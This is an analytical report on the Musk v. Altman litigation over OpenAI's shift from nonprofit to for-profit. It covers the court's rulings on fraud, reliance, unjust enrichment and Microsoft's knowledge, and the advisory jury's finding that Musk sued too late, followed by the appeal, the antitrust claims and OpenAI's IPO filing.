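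OpenAI argued that there was no promise. It called Altman's enthusiasm and Brockman's reported preference "expressions of present feeling", and cited decisions in which courts had found similar statements too vague, including one where a defendant said he was "committed" to a company. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified binding promises. In January she answered briefly that the statements concerned "a potential representation of fact", the existence and maintenance of the nonprofit structure. She did not discuss the cases on vagueness. Her answer is easier to accept if the September emails are replies to Musk's demand for a commitment, since someone who has just asked for a commitment may reasonably take the reply as more than an expression of present feeling.

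Brockman's notes were the judge's main evidence of intent, and she concluded that they "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. In that passage, she quoted him as writing that he couldn't say he was committed because it would be "a lie", but she left out his condition, which was that OpenAI converted within three months. She had quoted the whole sentence earlier in the order, but the omission matters because the condition supports OpenAI's reading.

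The November notes also came more than six weeks after the September assurances, and Brockman's wishes might have changed in between. Zilis had reported on 22 September that almost everyone at OpenAI had heard that the for-profit was "not happening", and that Altman was pleased. The notes are better evidence against the assurances of November and January. Because Brockman wrote them, they bear less directly on Altman's intentions, though Brockman did record Altman as saying on 6 November that if the other two would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Musk could add that by early March 2018, about five weeks after Brockman promised to try to remain a nonprofit, Altman was describing a "new commercial venture" to Microsoft.

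### Reliance, and the money Musk had already given

OpenAI's best evidence on reliance was Musk's own deposition testimony, because a person cannot rely on a statement without believing it. Musk testified that in 2017 he had begun to suspect that he was being "swindled" and that the two men really wanted a "closed-source maximum-profit entity".

Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk's suspicion of Altman and Brockman was not the same as knowing he could not trust them. They had repeatedly tried to reassure him, and Musk testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was" and that the nonprofit, open-source mission continued. He then paid millions of dollars more. Under California law, whether reliance was reasonable is a question for trial except in rare cases where the facts allow only one answer.

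The assurances could have influenced only a minority of the money Musk gave. Rent accounted for $12.7 million of the roughly $38 million total. The remaining $25 million or so equals five quarterly payments of $5 million. The order says these ran "from 2016 to 2017", but he cannot have paid in all eight quarters, because that would have totaled $40 million. OpenAI stated that the large donations ended in August 2017, the month before Altman's email. Musk's payments after leaving the board, all for rent, came to just under $10 million. So between a quarter and a third of his money followed the first contested assurance.

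Musk could not have given money in 2016 because of a promise made in September 2017. OpenAI argued that this undermined the fraud claim, but Gonzalez Rogers treated it as a question about damages or the filing deadline. Her approach is sound, because a lie that secures $10 million is still fraud even if the victim had already given $28 million before it was told. But the timing would have made it difficult for Musk to recover the earlier gifts as losses from the fraud.

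The rent is also ambiguous evidence of reliance. Musk kept paying it after the assurances, but he had started a year before them and may simply have continued. He did not restart the $5 million payments, which suggests that the assurances had not fully satisfied him. A jury could still have found that he would have stopped paying the rent too if he had known what Brockman was writing.

Constructive fraud requires a fiduciary or confidential relationship, in which the law expects one party to look after the other's interests. It does not require an intent to deceive. Musk argued that the alleged charitable trust created such a relationship, so this claim survived with the trust claim. Gonzalez Rogers did not separately examine whether a charity holding property in trust owes duties to the donor as well as to the charitable purpose. Musk later withdrew both fraud claims, so no jury decided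 them.

### Who received a benefit from Musk

The unjust-enrichment claim against OpenAI depended less on anyone's state of mind. Musk had to show that OpenAI had obtained a benefit through mistake, fraud, coercion or request. He alleged that OpenAI had accepted his money on an understanding about how it would operate and not kept to it.

OpenAI objected that California makes a plaintiff choose between suing for a wrong such as fraud and seeking the return of a benefit based on the same conduct. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk's two claims rested on different facts, because the unjust-enrichment claim concerned an implied agreement and the fraud claim concerned false statements. But OpenAI pointed out that the unjust-enrichment count in Musk's complaint accused it of obtaining his resources "under the false pretense" that it would use them for charity. The judge accepted his lawyers' confirmation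 at the hearing that this claim was now about an agreement.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had never expected payment. A donor who expects a substantial benefit in return has generally not made a charitable gift, and OpenAI said that expecting a charity to keep to conditions is different from expecting compensation. The judge found that the rule requiring an expectation of compensation applies to people who provide services and later seek their value. For example, a builder who repairs a roof must show that both sides expected payment. Musk was seeking to recover based on money he had given.

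The same claim failed against Microsoft because Musk had given his money to OpenAI, not to Microsoft, whose gains came from its own later investments. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence of a relationship between Musk and Microsoft from which she could imply a contract, and no evidence that Microsoft's gains were unjust beyond the evidence for aiding and abetting. Musk's lawyers conceded that the two claims relied on the same evidence and sought the same relief. Losing this one therefore mattered little to him, since California courts can order someone who aids a breach of fiduciary duty to give up the resulting gains. She also granted Microsoft judgment on tortious interference, a claim Musk conceded had failed along with his contract claim.

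### Microsoft's investments and what it knew

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI began before OpenAI had a for-profit arm. In 2016, Microsoft supplied discounted computing power in return for recognition as a sponsor. A Microsoft presentation from that August described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed Musk as a founder and co-chair. Microsoft made its main investments after Musk had left the board.

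| Date | Amount | Limit on Microsoft's return | Accompanying terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; exclusive one-year licence to sell one model, which had to stay closed-source during that year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More computing capacity; wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 | More computing capacity; wider rights to the technology |

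The three limits add up to $92 billion, the return Microsoft targeted in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024.

To win on aiding and abetting, Musk had to prove that Microsoft knew OpenAI's leaders were breaching a duty and gave them substantial help. At summary judgment, Microsoft contested only the knowledge requirement. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), the California Court of Appeal required "actual knowledge of the specific primary wrong", so suspecting that something is wrong is not enough. But a plaintiff can prove knowledge through circumstances showing that the defendant must have known.

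Gonzalez Rogers found "considerable evidence" on this point. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read Altman's commercial plans and wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes of an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives record a wish not "to get caught up in something" and a comment by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, about thinking through Musk's view of "closed openai". In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", presumably the risk of breaking the tax rule that a charity must not serve private interests. The judge also relied on evidence that Microsoft executives knew of OpenAI's nonprofit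 mission and knew that Musk was a major donor.

Microsoft replied that no witness had testified to telling it about any duty to Musk. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him, and OpenAI stated in its contracts with Microsoft that the deals would not breach an obligation to anyone else. Gonzalez Rogers held that this evidence contradicted Musk's but did not negate it, so the conflict had to go to trial. She also rejected Microsoft's argument that it did not intend to assist a breach, because California does not require intent in addition to knowledge.

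The evidence does not apply equally to each investment. Musk's evidence from before the first $1 billion consists of Scott's email and Microsoft's general knowledge of the mission. The October 2020 meeting came a month after Musk had publicly complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", so Nadella may only have been reacting to that complaint. The plan to remove the nonprofit from control is the clearest sign of a change in the charity's position, but Microsoft learned of it after investing $3 billion and before investing the next $10 billion.

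Knowing that donors might object is also different from knowing that OpenAI owed them a legal duty. The judge narrowed that difference when she accepted, in her analysis of the charitable trust, that Musk's conditions could match OpenAI's stated mission. Someone who knew the mission would then know what those conditions required, even without knowing that Musk had attached them to his gifts.

At trial Scott said the donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a Microsoft board member, not Musk. GeekWire reported that Scott later learned Hoffman was investing in the new for-profit. If the jurors believed Scott, the email was much weaker evidence about Musk, though it still showed concern that donors had paid for something different. Scott also testified that he had not known at the time whether OpenAI released its technology openly. Musk's lawyer then produced an earlier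 email in which Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, told Scott that OpenAI had been sharing its work "per their basic tenet".

Microsoft's lawyers told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that they had asked Nadella whether Musk had called him to object at each of three milestones in the partnership. He said no each time, although Musk had his personal number. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that its checks before investing had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". Scott told Musk's lawyer that he did not know whether those checks had covered compliance with nonprofit law.

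## The filing deadline, the trial and OpenAI's restructuring

The January order also left open whether Musk had sued in time, and that question eventually decided the case. California's statutes of limitations give plaintiffs three years to sue for fraud and two for the kind of unjust enrichment Musk alleged. He filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the cutoff dates were August 2021 for the fraud claim and August 2022 for the unjust-enrichment claim. Musk had made his last payment to OpenAI in September 2020, before either date.

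Musk therefore needed the discovery rule, under which the filing period starts only when the claimant learned, or should have learned, of the wrong. He said he did not discover how far OpenAI had changed until 2023. If so, both claims were filed on time.

### What Musk knew before August 2021

OpenAI argued that Musk had known since 2017, when he suspected he was being "swindled", or since 2019 at the latest. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had already rejected the 2017 date in her discussion of reliance, holding that suspicion is not knowledge. OpenAI had stronger documentary evidence for 2019. On 31 August 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the capped-profit subsidiary, six months before it became public. On 6 March 2019, Altman sent him a draft of the announcement. Musk replied to neither, according to the order on FindLaw. That July, Microsoft announced its first $1 billion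 investment.

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that its disclosures were "bare bones". Altman had told him in March 2019 that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". But the cap on profits was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after the company reached the cap. Musk called such a cap "illusory". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had given Musk the details of the cap or told him that the nonprofit had transferred "substantially all" of its assets.

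The judge concluded that these "competing narratives" had to be resolved at trial. She also quoted an appeals court's warning that anyone trying to win on this issue without a trial has an "extremely difficult burden", because what a person had notice of is usually a question of fact.

Her account of the background includes two statements by Musk that she did not weigh when she discussed the deadline. On 11 March 2019, the day of the announcement, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial stake in OpenAI's for-profit business, so he clearly knew it existed. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The second statement is more damaging to his case, because Musk says he gave his money on condition that OpenAI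 stay open source, and he was complaining about a breach of that condition 11 months before the August 2021 cut-off.

Musk could still argue that charities can own businesses, so knowing about a for-profit arm is different from knowing that it had absorbed nearly all of the charity's staff and technology. But under the discovery rule, what a claimant should have found out also counts, and a former co-chair who thought Microsoft had captured the organisation had good reason to ask questions.

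The unjust-enrichment claim was harder to defend as timely. Musk's lawyers had conceded that it rested on an implied agreement and not on fraud, so the three-year period for fraud did not apply. Musk had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the wrong before August 2022. He pointed to January 2023, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced their $10 billion deal, and Gonzalez Rogers left the dispute over the date for trial too.

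OpenAI did not argue in this motion that the charitable-trust claim was filed too late. The January order therefore contains no ruling on that question, although the trust claim became the main claim at trial.

### The restructuring and the remedies Musk wanted

By the time of the ruling, OpenAI had completed the restructuring that Musk had tried to stop. In May 2025 it dropped a plan to separate the business from the nonprofit's board. In October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated the change and did not object. California's signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's sent a letter of non-objection.

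The January ruling did not block or reverse OpenAI's restructuring or find OpenAI liable. But it allowed claims to proceed that could have led to an order against the new structure. Musk wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and wanted Altman and Brockman removed, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). He also wanted to end OpenAI's for-profit status, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported. A win at trial would not have guaranteed any of these, since the judge would have chosen the remedy.

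The money claim depended on C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, who attributed 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to Musk. Wazzan based the range on Musk's share of the funding before he left in 2018, his non-financial contributions, the stake he had proposed for himself in 2017 and his current stake in xAI. Wazzan used the range to calculate how much OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongfully gained.

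The defendants asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude most of his opinions, arguing that he had followed no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated 25 March, allowed him to testify. She wrote that the issue was whether his method was unreliable, not whether she agreed with him, and that the complaint about convenient factors concerned how much weight his evidence deserved. A damages expert may assume that the defendants are liable and then calculate what they owe.

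Microsoft also objected that Wazzan had not isolated the gains due to Microsoft's own alleged misconduct. Gonzalez Rogers replied that someone who aids and abets a wrong is liable for the wrong itself. She expected the jury to decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused harm. The defendants also said that Wazzan had counted some gains twice. She put off that issue until after the trial, adding that Musk could not recover the same money twice.

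Her decision to admit the estimate does not mean that the estimate is good. The 2017 stake was Musk's proposal for a company that the founders never set up together, and his share of xAI is a stake in a different business. The funding figures are more relevant, but a share of a charity's early donations does not translate directly into a share of what a company is worth years later, after Microsoft has invested billions of dollars and thousands of people have worked on its products.

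In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers kept most of the evidence about the attorneys general from the jury. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the restructuring had involved negotiations with both offices, but not that the offices had let it proceed. She treated the press releases announcing the decisions as hearsay. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about them. She also noted that California's memorandum, by its own terms, had "no impact on any other case".

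Gonzalez Rogers also excluded one of Musk's exhibits on the filing deadline, a former OpenAI executive's May 2024 posts about his reasons for leaving. Musk wanted to use the posts to show that he had no reason to discover the change sooner. She pointed out that Musk had said he reached his conclusion and hired lawyers to investigate in 2023, so posts from 2024 could not explain when he found out.

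### Why the jury was only advisory

On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, Musk withdrew the fraud and constructive-fraud claims, so he no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman meant to deceive him in 2017. The trial would cover breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and the claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of duty.

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal court for the kinds of claim that English common-law courts used to hear, such as a suit for damages. It does not cover equitable claims, which judges historically decided alone, such as claims to enforce a trust or to make a wrongdoer hand over profits. When the parties have no right to a jury, the federal rules let a judge use an advisory one, but the judge must still make the findings of fact. Jurors in *Musk v. Altman* would therefore give their view on liability, and Gonzalez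 Rogers would decide both the claims and any remedy.

### The evidence on timing and the verdict

The Ringer (2026) reported that Musk testified he had come to understand OpenAI's transformation in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. By then, he said, he had concluded that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business with a $20 billion valuation. In January he had relied on having discovered this in 2023. The 2022 date was still after the trust claim's cut-off of August 2021, but it put the unjust enrichment claim at risk, because that claim was too late if he had understood the change by the spring of 2022.

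OpenAI offered evidence that Musk had known by 2021, including his old posts and emails and the term sheet. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo warned jurors that the defence would "wave around emails or term sheets" and told them not to be tricked by it. William Savitt, for OpenAI, said that deadlines exist because evidence disappears and people forget. His team had counted between 150 and 200 occasions on which witnesses said they could not remember something, and he said nearly all of them were on Musk's side. The count was an advocate's, and forgetting an email does not prove that a witness understood it at the time. But it was awkward for Musk, because his case on the deadline depended heavily on his own account of what he had known and when.

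The verdict form put the filing deadline first, and both sides had agreed to its instructions in advance. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They "didn't make it past the first question", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

| Claim | Deadline | Cut-off for discovery | Did OpenAI raise the deadline in its January motion? | Outcome |
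|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3 years | August 2021 | Yes | Withdrawn before trial |
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 2021 | No | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 2022 | Yes | Too late |

FindLaw's report on the verdict gives the same periods for the two claims that went to the jury. The Ringer reverses them, but the January order confirms that unjust enrichment had the two-year limit.

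Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026), adding that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. According to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026), she had scheduled the remedies phase to start that day. The verdict made that phase unnecessary, so neither she nor the jurors had to decide whether Wazzan's estimate was right.

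### Why the same evidence led to different results

Judge Gonzalez Rogers had already seen the main documents on timing in January, when she had to read every ambiguous email in Musk's favour. Musk's testimony that he learned the truth in 2023, together with the gaps in what Altman had told him, was enough to get the case to trial. The jurors in May did not have to read the evidence in his favour. They could disbelieve him, or accept that he had not known everything and still decide that he should have found out sooner.

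The withdrawal of the fraud claims may also have made a difference. For a fraud claim to be late, Musk had to have had notice that Altman and Brockman had lied to him, while the trust claim required only notice that OpenAI was using his gifts for something other than their purpose. His complaint of September 2020 is much better evidence of the second than of the first, so a juror could find that he had notice of the change in use but not of the lie.

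His description of a gradual transformation had a weakness too. If the wrong was the creation of OpenAI LP in 2019, he had heard about it from Altman at the time. If it was Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, he had sued in time under either deadline, but he had to explain why that deal was a separate wrong and not just a larger version of what he had complained about in 2020. The jurors did not give reasons, so nobody can say which of these points persuaded them.

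### The appeal and the antitrust claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. He called the result a "calendar technicality" and argued that nobody had ruled on the merits. He also said the precedent would encourage people "to loot charities". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called Gonzalez Rogers an activist who had used the jury "as a fig leaf".

Musk is right that the merits remain undecided, but that is not a ground for reversal, because a claim filed too late fails however strong it is. The outcome also does not mean that OpenAI handled its charitable assets properly. To win an appeal, Musk would need to show a legal error, such as a wrong instruction on the discovery rule, or persuade the court that the finding on timing was clearly mistaken. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle because the issue was factual, according to Fortune.

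The advisory jury complicates this slightly. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, though using a jury helps make an outcome look legitimate. The appeal court would review the judge's findings, not the jury's. Musk could argue that the judge adopted the verdict without weighing the evidence herself, citing her remark that she had always intended to accept it. But she also said that substantial evidence supported the jurors, and appeal courts defer heavily to a trial judge's findings of fact as well.

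A party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them. Phase two still contained nine of Musk's claims, most of them antitrust claims alleging monopolisation, unlawful acquisitions and agreements that restrain trade. It also contained OpenAI's counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether Gonzalez Rogers had entered a separate judgment on the phase-one claims or whether Musk had formally filed his appeal.

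The verdict did not dispose of the antitrust claims, because they do not depend on the promises of 2017. But Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would make them no easier to prove. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk won an order in July that could lead the court to consider the claims, but also noted Gonzalez Rogers' scepticism.

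### OpenAI's plans to go public

The verdict removed the most immediate legal threat to a stock-market listing. Investors would have been wary of buying shares while a judge considered whether to remove the company's chief executive and president or undo its corporate form. Three weeks later, on 8 June, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a US company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. The company had been considering a listing before the trial ended, so the verdict probably did more to clear an obstacle than to prompt the decision. It had not set a date, according to Wehner's (2026) *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. A successful appeal could still bring back the trust claim, and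 with it the request to change how OpenAI is run.
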